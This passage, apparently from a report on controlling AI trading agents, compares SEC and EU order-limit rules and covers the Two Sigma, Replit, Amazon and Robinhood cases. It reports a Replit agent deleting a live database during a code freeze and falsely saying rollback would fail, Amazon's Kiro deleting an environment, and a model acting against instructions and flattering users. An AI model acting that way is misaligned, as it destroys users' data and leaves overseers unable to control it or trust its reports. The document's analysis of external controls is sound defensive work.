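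These checks catch different mistakes. In one of the SEC's examples, someone swaps the price and the quantity, so that an order for 2,000 shares at $2 becomes an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit limit treats them the same, but a price check rejects the second one.

The 2011 text does not mention a kill switch. A broker can partly replicate one by cutting a customer's threshold to zero, which blocks new orders but does not cancel those already waiting in the market.

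The limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy the software from a seller that is independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may adjust a limit. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of these controls "would be policing itself". The rule's one exception lets a broker use a written contract to hand some regulatory checks, such as watching for market manipulation, to another registered broker that knows the end customer better. The first broker cannot hand over the credit, price or size limits.

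For an AI agent's orders, these rules in effect require a control outside the model. The broker's code has to check each order after the agent sends it. An instruction to the agent would not qualify, nor would a setting that the agent can change with one of its tools, though a customer can add both for her own protection.

### What RTS 6 adds

RTS 6 covers more of an order's life than the American rule does.

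| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trading covered | Nearly every order a broker sends to an exchange or similar market | Trading in which a computer sets at least one term of the order |
| Checks before an order leaves | Credit or capital, price, size, duplicates | Price, value, volume, number of messages, repeated executions, market and credit risk |
| Cancelling waiting orders | Not mentioned | The firm must be able to cancel any or all of them immediately |
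| Information during trading | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Alerts within five seconds |
| Reconciliation | Not mentioned | In real time, if the outside records arrive in real time |
| Testing | Not mentioned | Before first use and after substantial changes |
| Yearly check | Review, with certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment, with approval by senior management |

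RTS 6 requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders". A full kill switch also stops new orders. Other articles cover this by requiring firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, and requiring brokers that give customers direct access to be able to stop a customer's orders. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

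The "execution throttle" counts how many times a strategy has acted. After a set number of repeats, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The stop doesn't need a person's approval, unlike at Citigroup in 2021.

Under RTS 6, a firm may release a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it. This is maker-checker approval for a few exceptions, and it is much stricter than a soft block that the trader can click past.

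The alert must appear within five seconds, but staff need only respond "in a timely manner", with no fixed time limit. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-second wait for an alert would have cost about $850,000. Even a prompt alert does not help if nobody acts on it, as happened at Citigroup in 2022.

Firms must test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. Before releasing it, they must also limit how many securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of markets it uses. These starting limits suit AI agents because testing can easily miss an agent's rare mistakes.

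Firms must check once a year that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades from the previous six months. That margin may be too small for a broker whose customers are adopting agents quickly. If the number of agents doubles after the test and they all react to the same news, traffic could more than double.

### Choosing the number

Neither law specifies how high a limit should be. The SEC expects brokers to consider a customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to document the decision. Under RTS 6, firms must consider their capital, trading strategy, risk tolerance and experience. A useful limit is tight enough to block faulty orders without interrupting ordinary trading.

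Suppose a customer places 100 orders a year: 50 for $400, 30 for $800, 15 for $1,500, 4 for $3,000 and 1 for $6,000. The broker wants to catch orders entered with an extra zero, such as $4,000 instead of $400. The table shows how many of the 100 orders each limit would reject if all were entered correctly, and how many if all had an extra zero.

| Limit per order | Correct orders rejected | Orders with an extra zero rejected |
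|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| $3,500 | 1 | 100 |
| $5,000 | 1 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 0 | 20 |
| $50,000 | 0 | 1 |

For this customer, a $3,500 limit is better than a $5,000 one because it catches twice as many mistakes and still rejects only one correct order. The broker can learn this only from her order history. A single limit for all customers would have to be high enough for the wealthiest, so it would miss most other customers' mistakes. A newly connected agent has no history, so it makes sense to start with a low limit and raise it as the record grows.

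Rejecting correct orders also causes problems. If the customer's $6,000 order was a sale in a falling market, she loses money while she waits for someone to release it. And if a limit rejects correct orders every week, staff will be tempted to set it far too high to be useful.

### Why a limit per order needs a cumulative one

A per-order limit does not restrict the number of orders. An agent that buys $3,000 of shares every 240 seconds never reaches the $3,500 limit. In a full trading day it would buy $291,000 of shares, if the account had the money.

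A cumulative limit caps the total value of orders over a period, and the right period depends on how fast the customer trades. The American rule's "short period of time" suits a program like Knight's, which traded more than a thousand times a second, but it may not suit a slow agent. If the broker allows $10,000 in any ten minutes, this agent will never reach the limit, because it can place at most three orders in that time, totaling $9,000. A limit of $15,000 a day would stop it after the fifth order, 16 minutes after the first. A broker with both fast and slow customers needs a daily limit as well as a short-period one.

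The SEC insisted that brokers count each order as soon as it enters the market, because exposure builds up quickly. But some trading strategies involve canceling nearly all orders before they fill, and counting these in full would greatly overstate the risk, so the SEC lets brokers discount waiting orders according to the chance that they will fill. If 5% of a customer's orders usually fill, the broker could let it enter $20 million of orders under a $1 million threshold.

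The weakness of this method is that a malfunction can change the percentage of orders that fill. If a faulty program offers to pay too much, many sellers will accept, and the whole $20 million might fill. The SEC requires brokers to monitor their models' accuracy, but a model that has been accurate for years could still be wrong during a malfunction.

Brokers can also split a customer's limit between exchanges. In the SEC's example, a $1 million limit across five exchanges becomes $200,000 at each, and the customer cannot move unused amounts between exchanges. An order for $300,000 at one exchange would then fail even if the customer had bought nothing else, but the split guarantees that the total stays within $1 million. No one provides that guarantee when a customer connects one agent to accounts at five brokers, because each broker counts only its own orders.

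### What supervisors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money complied with RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many stopped any order that breached a control from leaving their systems.

The FCA also found problems in how firms managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff only weakly understood how they worked. A few self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm, with two of the ten firms.

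A limit can become useless over time if no one is clearly responsible for it, as happened with the price threshold that Citigroup raised in 2020 and then failed to review. The FCA worked from documents, data and meetings, which make it easier to confirm that a limit exists than that it is set at the right level.

The finding most relevant to AI agents is that firms using other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and that some did not understand well how the algorithms had been developed. Many brokers and customers who use AI agents will be in the same position, because the language model belongs to an AI company and they cannot inspect it.

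ESMA (2026), the EU's securities markets regulator, reported similar results in a briefing for national supervisors. ESMA and the national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had these controls, but practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing is not binding, but supervisors can use it when they inspect firms.

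### When an agent's order counts as algorithmic trading

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines a parameter of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity. An AI agent that decides to buy 40 shares and sends the order meets this test.

ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer determines an order's parameters, even when a person approves each order. A broker therefore cannot take an agent outside RTS 6 by adding an "approve" button. This position is sensible because people readily approve an agent's requests.

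The boundary is less sensible for agents that only recommend trades, because a customer who copies an agent's figures without thinking is no safer than if the agent had filled in the order for her. If software only tells a trader about an opportunity, and the trader then places the order without an algorithm, ESMA does not treat it as algorithmic trading. An agent that fills in an order form for a customer to approve is therefore covered, but one that recommends the same trade in a chat, for the customer to type in herself, may not be.

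ESMA also says that algorithms must be "testable and controllable". It wants firms to retest them after a material change, such as a new data feed, a new outside supplier or a retrained machine-learning component. It warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm whose agent uses an outside model would need to know when the supplier changes that model.

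In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 covers customers' orders whether a person, a trading algorithm or an AI agent produced them, so the definition hardly matters there.

### Who is responsible for a customer's agent

A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6, according to ESMA. If one market participant's algorithm creates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm also counts as trading algorithmically. If a customer with direct electronic access is not an investment firm, the firm that provides the access is solely responsible for compliance.

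Each of these answers makes the regulated firm responsible, which suggests that a broker would be responsible for a private customer's agent. But ESMA's examples are about firms, and a customer who connects an agent to her broker's app may not have direct electronic access in the legal sense. For customers who do have it, RTS 6 requires every order to pass through limits that only the provider may set or change.

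The American rule holds a broker responsible for every order sent under its identifier. But a retail broker may send its customers' orders through a second broker that is a member of the exchange. The second broker must then set the credit threshold, although, as the SEC acknowledged, it may see only the retail broker's combined trading. A threshold high enough for all of that trading would not stop an agent from emptying one customer's account, so the customer depends on her own broker's checks.

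The rule also requires brokers to restrict their trading systems to approved persons and accounts. The SEC expected brokers to vet the people with access and verify their identity. When an AI agent trades through a customer's account, the broker has approved the account and knows the customer, but it may know nothing about the agent.

### An affordable order that nobody intended

Suppose a customer has $20,000 in cash and tells her agent to put $500 into a cheap index fund. The agent confuses two ticker symbols and buys $5,000 of shares in a small company.

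The order would go through even if every check required by Rule 15c3-5 worked perfectly. It passes the credit check because the account can pay. Its price is close to the market, its size is ordinary and there is no earlier order for it to duplicate. The customer is allowed to trade the stock, and no exchange has paused trading in it.

This follows from the rule's purpose, which is to limit the "financial exposure of the broker or dealer". A customer who pays in full exposes the broker to almost no loss, so her credit limit is in effect her whole balance. That limit protects the broker much better than it protects her.

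The rule does mention finer limits "by sector, security, or otherwise", where appropriate. A $1,000 cap per stock on orders placed by agents would have blocked this purchase, but not a mistaken purchase of $500. To catch that, the broker's code would need a list of the securities the customer had agreed to buy.

Checks for duplicate orders have a similar gap. If an agent misses a confirmation and repeats its order after 240 seconds, the repeat may get past a check that covers only the previous minute. A check that covers a whole day would catch it, but would also reject orders from a customer who meant to buy the same amount twice. The SEC suggests considering each customer's trading history, but this helps little when the customer has only recently started using an agent.

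### Do agents need rules of their own?

*GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, states that FINRA's rules are "intended to be technologically neutral" and apply to AI as to any other tool. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a New York conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He added that having accountable people would become more important as systems became more autonomous.

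According to the chapter, agents may also exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and their reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms may need supervisory procedures specific to each type of agent, including ways to track and restrict its actions. Ruppert lists trade execution agents among the types that FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore, and says that agents may be less predictable than traditional supervision assumes. His article creates no new requirements, and the chapter offers points for firms to consider.

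Both texts deal mainly with agents that brokers use themselves. If the agent belongs to a customer, the broker may not be able to test the model, read its instructions or find out when its maker updates it.

There is a strong case for neutral rules on order limits, because a $10,000 order breaches a $5,000 limit whoever or whatever placed it. A separate rule for agents would have to define them, and firms would have a reason to design products that fall just outside the definition. ESMA has already had to address the possible claim that a human click makes a firm's trading non-algorithmic. Neutral rules also cover whatever replaces today's agents.

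The case for specific rules is that order limits leave gaps. Testing rules are harder to apply to agents than to algorithms that repeat their behaviour. Credit limits do not protect a customer from her own agent. The American rule requires a threshold for each customer and one for the broker as a whole, but none for a group of customers whose agents run on the same model. As in the earlier example of 240 agents, if a false headline makes all these agents buy the same stock, every customer can stay within her limit, and the broker's overall threshold may be too high to stop them.

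The two positions can be combined. Limits on the size, price and total value of orders work without a definition of an AI agent, and rewriting them would achieve little. But a total limit across agents that share a model works only if the broker knows which orders come from those agents.

A kill switch for agents requires the broker to know which orders each agent placed. RTS 6 already requires firms to know which algorithm generated each order, while the SEC expected brokers only to know the customer. A broker that records only the account could not cancel an agent's purchases without also cancelling a stop order that the customer placed herself to protect her savings.

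## Two Sigma and Replit: control over changes to models and software

EU rules require firms to retest a trading algorithm after a substantial change, which they can do only if they know it has changed. Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades on the forecasts of computer models, failed for 21 months to notice that an employee was altering live models. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had declared a freeze on changes.

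### What release approval and a change freeze protect against

Release approval is maker-checker approval for software. One engineer writes a change, and a different person reads it, checks the test results and approves it for live use. This protects the firm against the engineer's mistakes and changes it never agreed to. It also produces a list of releases with dates and names. If a program that worked on Wednesday malfunctions on Thursday, an engineer can look up what the firm released in between and whom to ask about it.

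A change freeze covers a period when a failure would be expensive or help would be hard to find, such as the end of the financial year or a public holiday. It also makes faults easier to diagnose, because a fault that first appears in the second week of a freeze probably did not come from a new release. Staff can start by checking the data, the network or the market.

Both controls depend on changes being few, dated and made by an identifiable person. Knight Capital's 2012 release, which was not installed on one server, met these conditions, so a colleague would have known what to check and when.

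### Fourteen models at Two Sigma

The SEC settled a case against Two Sigma on 16 January 2025. According to its order, the firm's models took some of their settings from a database that many employees could edit. An employee who built models could change a live model's forecasts by changing a number in the database, without approval. Staff had recognised this weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings.

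The SEC filed its complaint against the modeler himself, Jian Wu, eight months later. Its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises the allegations that he secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. Prosecutors announced criminal charges the same day. If the dates are right, the changes began about 32 months after staff recognised the weakness, so fixing it within two and a half years would have prevented all of them.

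Wu allegedly made changes that caused his models to largely copy other Two Sigma models, told the firm that their forecasts were unique, and earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. A copied forecast can do harm even if the original is good. If a fund gives ten models equal weight, each accounts for 10% of its decisions. If one model starts to copy another, the copied forecast accounts for 20%, and the fund takes larger positions based on that forecast than its managers intended.

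The changes raised some clients' returns by more than $400 million and lowered others' by $165 million. The gains could not offset the losses because they belonged to different clients. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and paid $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of whistleblower protection rules.

Order limits and reconciliation would probably not have exposed the changes. The trades were real, and a duplicated forecast alters the size of many ordinary orders instead of producing one absurd order. Removing editing rights from everyone who did not need them would have been the most direct protection. A program could also have compared the live settings with an approved copy every night, as long as modelers could not edit the copy.

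Two Sigma could also have checked the models' output. If two models that used to disagree about a third of all stocks now agree about nearly all of them, something has changed, even if nobody knows where. The changes affected fourteen models in 21 months, or about one every six weeks, so one person comparing the output monthly could have kept up.

### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from a customer's description. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business network SaaStr, tried it in a twelve-day experiment, according to NDTV. In a post on 18 July 2025 that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had deleted his entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown".

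The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but it did, and he recovered the data himself. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option. If he had believed it, he might have given up on recoverable data. Likewise, if a trading agent reports after a fault that it has cancelled all of a customer's orders, she should check with the broker.

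Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed two days later that the agent had deleted data from the live database, and called this "unacceptable". The company began separating each customer's development database, where the agent can experiment, from the live one. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a "planning-only" mode, in which a customer can discuss changes with the agent without putting live software at risk. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit also promised to enforce code freezes. Separating the databases is probably the most useful of these changes, because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

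The Replit incident shows that an agent may make a change it has been told not to make if its permissions allow it. This matters just as much when the database holds trading settings. However, the incident did not involve a securities system, and a single case does not show how often agents ignore a freeze. The agent was also a 2025 product, and its successors may follow instructions better.

The comparison does not hold for recovery. According to The Stack, a Replit rollback restores the code, the database and the agent's conversation. A broker could also restore an agent's settings and notes, but it could not undo any share purchases the agent had made since.

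### Amazon's outages

Replit and its customer agreed on what had happened, but Amazon and the press disagree about how far AI tools caused a series of outages at the company.

In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed in one region. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

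Both accounts could be true. Someone may have given the agent too much access, and the agent may then have used it in a way an engineer would not have. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the access controls, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is consistent with its explanation.

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written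 code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon's response is also disputed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the Financial Times' report that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this, according to Fortune (2026). The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary measures, reported from internal documents, to add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical retail systems.

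The denial and the temporary measures are compatible if the measures apply to every change, whether or not an AI tool helped with it. That rule would also be better, because the engineer who trusted the wiki advice made the change himself, and a rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied.

### A freeze as an instruction or as a missing permission

A freeze that exists only as an instruction, such as "make no changes until Monday", works only if the model obeys it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks acted against an instruction during internal use, and that the company then paused access to it.

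An agent can also lose an instruction. Rolling its conversation back to Thursday may erase a freeze that the customer declared on Friday. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well over long sessions.

To enforce a freeze, the firm removes the agent's permission to change anything. The agent gets a login that can read the live settings but not edit them, and the release system rejects new software from everyone except a named emergency team. The firm can test this by trying to make a harmless change from the agent's login during the freeze, which should fail.

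A trading agent complicates this because it needs some permissions to do its job. The firm can let it place orders while stopping it from editing its own instructions, tools and limits. To stop trading too, the firm has to block new orders but still let the agent or a person cancel open ones. Otherwise an order placed before the freeze could fill while nobody is allowed to cancel it.

Removing permissions works only if the firm removes the right ones. Amazon attributed the December outage to a role that had access it should not have had. But permissions are easier to check than a model's compliance with instructions, because a program can list every login able to edit a live system, and no such list is possible for the situations in which a model will disregard an instruction.

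### How an agent can change without a release

Even a perfectly enforced freeze covers only what the firm controls. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, instructions, memory and data, each of which can change while the firm's own code stays the same.

| What changes | Who changes it | Does a freeze on the firm's code prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | The AI company that supplies it | No |
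| The prompt, meaning the agent's written instructions | An employee, the customer or the agent | Only if the prompt is part of the frozen code |
| Stored memory | Usually the agent | No |
| A data source | A data supplier, or anyone who writes what the agent reads | No |

AI companies may update a model without changing the name that customers' software uses to call it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it because it had made the model too flattering. A trading agent with the same fault might agree too readily when its owner suggests putting all her savings into one stock. The broker's own list of releases would not show the model update.

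Prompts change more often. If 1,000 customers each edit their agent's instructions once a month, there will be about 33 edits a day, and spending ten minutes reviewing each would take five and a half hours. Most edits will be harmless, but replacing "keep it cautious" with "be less cautious" may change an agent's trading more than a new version of the software does.

An agent's memory can change after every decision. An agent that has lost money on a sale might save the note "selling in a falling market was a mistake", read it the next day and hold a stock it would otherwise have sold. If it saves one note per decision and decides every 240 seconds, it changes itself about 97 times in a trading day. By Friday, it differs slightly from the agent the firm tested on Monday.

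The outdated wiki at Amazon is an example of the last row in the table, because the tool's advice depended on a page that no one would have thought of as software. A trading agent's choices can likewise change when a supplier rewrites its company summaries or a news site changes how it words headlines. The six-month study of live trading agents found that even displaying the same market data differently can alter what an agent selects.

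Two Sigma had an early form of this problem because its settings were outside the code. But those settings were in one database that the firm owned and could have locked, whereas it cannot lock an AI company's computers or a newspaper's website.

### Fixing the model version

The simplest response to silent model updates is to ask the supplier for a fixed version. AI companies often offer a model under both a general name, which may later point to a newer version, and a dated name, which should always refer to the same version. A firm that uses the dated name can choose when to switch and test the new version first.

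Fixing the model version does not prevent changes to prompts, memory or data, and a fixed model can still respond differently to the same input. The supplier also eventually retires old versions. A firm that has kept one for a year may then have to take a year's changes at once, on a date it did not choose. A broker cannot fix the version if the customer uses her own agent and the broker sees only its orders.

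### Replaying past sessions

Before switching to a new version, the firm can replay old decisions. It stores everything the agent received for each decision, including prices, news, account balance, instructions and notes. It then gives the same material to the new version and compares the resulting orders with the original ones, without sending the new orders to the market.

The firm should also replay the old version, because it may not repeat its own decisions. Suppose that in 1,000 replayed decisions the old version gives a different order from the original in 50 cases, and the new version does so in 200. Most of the 200 differences then probably come from the change of version. A person who spends 30 seconds on each of them can read them all in 100 minutes, while the replayed prices stay fixed.

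Replays are less useful for testing a whole day of trading. If the old version bought shares at 10:00 and the new one does not, the recorded balance at 10:04 includes shares that the new version never bought. From that point in the replay, the firm needs a simulated account and, if the orders are large enough to move prices, a simulated market.

A new model may also have an advantage in a replay that it won't have in live trading. If its training data include news from after the replayed sessions, it may have learned that a company went bankrupt and avoid the stock for that reason. The firm can reduce this problem by using sessions from after the training data end, but it will have few of those when the model is new.

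OpenAI also tested new safeguards by replaying sessions in which its model had misbehaved. It cautions that the model might not repeat those actions, because of randomness and because the company could not reconstruct the original conditions exactly. A replay without misbehaviour therefore does not prove that the fault is gone. The company also concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every possible behaviour, and it restored only limited, monitored access to the model.

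### Releasing a change in stages

Trading firms can limit a new version in the same way, by giving it to a few accounts before the rest. A firm with 10,000 agents could reasonably start with 100, which would make 9,700 decisions a day at 97 each. If the old version makes a serious mistake in one decision out of 500, the firm should expect about 19 mistakes a day from these accounts. A new version that makes serious mistakes twice as often would produce about 39, a large enough difference to notice on the first day. A single test account would average less than one mistake a day with either version, so the firm might need weeks to tell them apart.

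The comparison depends on someone recognising the mistakes. A wrong purchase is easy to identify if the customer named the stock she wanted, but not if she only asked for "something promising".

A staged release also cannot reveal problems that appear only at full scale. If 100 agents each buy $1,500 of a small company's shares, they spend $150,000, but all 10,000 agents would spend $15 million and might drive up the price they pay. And the firm can stage only the changes it controls. If a supplier updates the model behind a general name, all 10,000 agents may get the new version on the same day.

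### Keeping the limits constant

A limit in the broker's code still applies even if nobody notices that the agent has changed, but an agent can change a lot without breaching a limit. Suppose a customer has $20,000 in an index fund, with limits of $1,000 per order and $5,000 of purchases a day. Her agent used to make one small purchase a month. After a model update, it sells the fund and buys shares in small companies, five orders a day. After four days it has moved all her savings without breaching either limit.

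The broker's code can catch this by comparing an agent's recent trading with its past trading, much as Two Sigma could have compared its models' forecasts with earlier ones. If an agent jumps from one order a month to five a day, the code could automatically return it to a low limit, say $500 a day, until the customer confirms that she wants the change. The check would not undo her loss from the first day's trading, and it might miss an agent that changed gradually over several months. The broker can also apply the low limit whenever it learns of a new model or prompt, without first working out whether the change is dangerous.

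Constant limits are settings too, so they also need protection from unapproved changes. Release approval and a change freeze suit them well because changes to limits are usually few, dated and made by identifiable people. A broker could freeze its limits over the year-end holidays while its customers' agents keep changing. The freeze would have to cover every login that can edit the limits, including those of its engineers' coding agents.

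## Retail brokers that let AI agents trade, 2026

On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that buy and sell shares for them. Robinhood (2026) announced that each agent would trade in a separate account, using only the money its owner had put there. The separate account also lets the broker stop an agent without cancelling orders the customer has personally placed in other accounts.

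Seven of the 14 brokers that the review site StockBrokers.com examined in September ran their own connection for agents, according to Wang and Saxena (2026). Their paper, *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, audits the safeguards on agents that trade options and covers the products of eight brokers.

### Connecting an agent to Robinhood

The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use external apps. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer enters the address of Robinhood's MCP server in her AI platform, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, and logs in. Robinhood then prompts her to open an "Agentic account", which she has to do on a computer. She must already have an ordinary Robinhood account in good standing.

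The agent can then use the tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, including one that simulates an order and returns warnings, one that places an order and one that cancels an order. Robinhood mentions no requirement to simulate an order before placing it. The warnings therefore resemble soft blocks, except that an agent may never request them.

Robinhood gives a customer's AI agent much broader access to read than to trade. The agent can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. An agent that has to judge the customer's overall risk needs some of this data, but it has little need for the account numbers. Once the data reach the AI company, that company's terms apply instead of Robinhood's.

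An agent that buys shares only with cash cannot spend more than its account holds. Suppose the customer in the earlier example moves only $2,000 of her $20,000 into the agent's account. If the agent then confuses the two ticker symbols, it cannot buy $5,000 of the wrong company's shares, though it can still spend the full $2,000 on them.

Robinhood sends a push notification for every trade and shows the agent's activity in its app. These records come from the broker, so they are more reliable than the agent's own notes. However, each notification arrives after the trade. An agent that places a $500 order every four minutes spends $2,000 on four orders in 12 minutes, and a customer in an hour-long meeting may not see those notifications until it ends.

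A Robinhood customer can disconnect the agent with one tap, which the company presents as a way to pause trading. Robinhood did not specify in its announcement whether disconnecting also cancels open orders, as a full kill switch would, so the customer would be wise to check for any and cancel them manually.

### When an order needs approval

At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". It also warned that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it not to ask. Approval therefore seems to have depended on the conversation between the customer and the agent. If a customer types "always ask me first", the agent will probably ask before trading, but the request is an instruction to the model rather than a control outside it.

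On the same day, Robinhood launched a credit card for agents with stricter controls. Customers could set a spending limit that only they controlled and require manual approval for every purchase.

In September, Robinhood added "Robinhood Agents", which customers set up in its mobile app, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*. The comparison site Finder, which earns money from featured partners, says these agents need approval for each trade by default. Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents in November, and some customers did not have them yet.

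The default is an improvement because it now gives customers who never open the settings a chance to stop a bad order. That benefit may not last long. Citigroup's traders and Anthropic's testers both approved things they should have stopped, and the testers became worse at catching them with practice.

Robinhood also plans "Agent Loops", in which agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule. This will be hard to combine with the owner's approval of trades. If an agent is due to sell while its owner is asleep, it can either wait for her approval, by which time the price may have changed, or sell without it.

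### Who pays for a mistake

Under Robinhood's terms, customers assume all risk for trades made by their AI agents. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* points out that this applies even if the agent did not ask the customer first. Robinhood warns in the terms that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", yet makes customers responsible for monitoring them.

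Robinhood's support team helps with disputes and can compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. It is unclear how the team would know what a customer asked an outside agent to do, because the customer types those instructions into another company's product and Robinhood says it does not monitor these agents. Keeping a copy of the conversation could help a customer who expects to complain.

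A Robinhood customer who proves that an AI agent made a mistake would not automatically be entitled to her money back, because the trade is binding and Robinhood's terms exclude responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions.

### How much the agents trade

About 200,000 Robinhood customers had opened agentic accounts by September and had traded more than $1.6 billion through them, according to company figures reported by Finder. On 27 October, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that these accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the earnings call. The transcript gives two different numbers for Robinhood's paying subscribers, so its figures need some caution.

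If both numbers are right, the average agentic account holds roughly $1,250. Robinhood has no minimum deposit, so many accounts may be empty, and the others would then hold more on average. Sci-Tech Today's *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings* reports that Robinhood had 28.7 million funded customers and $396 billion on its platform at the end of September. Fewer than 1% of its customers had therefore opened an account for an agent, and those accounts held less than 0.1% of the money.

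The trading volume also gives a rough idea of how many orders a broker would have to review. The number must be far below the earlier figure of 625 a second for constantly active agents, because $1.6 billion over about 80 trading days is only $20 million a day:

| Average order | Orders a day | Orders a second | Reviewers needed at 20 seconds an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 200,000 | 8.5 | 171 |
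| $500 | 40,000 | 1.7 | 34 |

The calculation relies on a guess at the average order size and assumes that orders are spread evenly while the stock market is open. Still, it suggests that Robinhood's staff could read every order that agents place today, though at considerable expense. If agents began to trade in continuous loops, staff would soon be unable to read them all.

### Options, and a trade with a missing half

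At first, Robinhood's agents could trade only shares. In July the company announced that they could also trade options, and some options trades can lose more than the customer deposited.

An option gives its buyer the right to trade 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until an expiry date. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller keeps the premium but must complete the trade if the buyer exercises the option.

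Traders often limit the risk of selling an option by buying another. In an example from Wang and Saxena, an agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95. The customer collects a net $1 a share, or $100 for the contract. If the shares become worthless, she has to buy 100 of them for $10,000, but the put she bought lets her sell them for $9,500. After subtracting the $100 she collected, she loses $400.

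If the agent leaves out the protective put, or its order for that put fails, the customer again has to pay $10,000 for worthless shares, but she has nobody to sell them to. She loses $9,900, almost 25 times as much as with the put. The table compares the two positions at expiry.

| Share price at expiry | Result with the protective put | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | +$100 | +$100 |
| $98 | −$100 | −$100 |
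| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

For simplicity, both columns use $100 as the amount the customer collected. If she had not bought the protective put, she would have collected somewhat more, so her worst loss would be slightly below $9,900.

The results are identical unless the price falls below $95, so an agent could trade without protection for months and appear to be doing well. An approval screen might not help, because a request to sell one put and collect a premium looks routine, and the customer would have to notice that a line is missing from the order.

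A limit on order size can miss it too. The order is for a single contract, and it brings money in instead of spending it. The broker's code would have to calculate the most that the whole position could lose:

**worst loss with the protective put = ($100 − $95 − $1) × 100 = $400**

**worst loss without it = ($100 − $1) × 100 = $9,900**

With a $1,000 cap on the maximum loss, the code would accept the complete trade and reject the incomplete one. It needs only the strikes, the premiums and the number of contracts, not the agent's reasons for the trade.

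The code also has to handle trades that only half go through. If the agent sends the two puts as separate orders, the sale may fill before the purchase does, leaving the sold put unprotected. Closing the protective put early has the same effect. Sending both puts as one combined order avoids the problem when the trade opens, and Wang and Saxena found one small project that always does this.

A trader who sells an "uncovered" call, meaning she does not own the shares, has no limit on her loss, whereas a put seller's loss stops growing when the share price reaches zero. If she sells a call with a strike of $100 and the price rises to $300, she loses $20,000 per contract, less the premium. She can end up owing the broker more than she deposited. In 2018, after the price of natural gas jumped 18%, a fund run by people that had sold uncovered gas options told about 290 clients that their money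 was gone and that they might owe more.

### Eight brokers' rules

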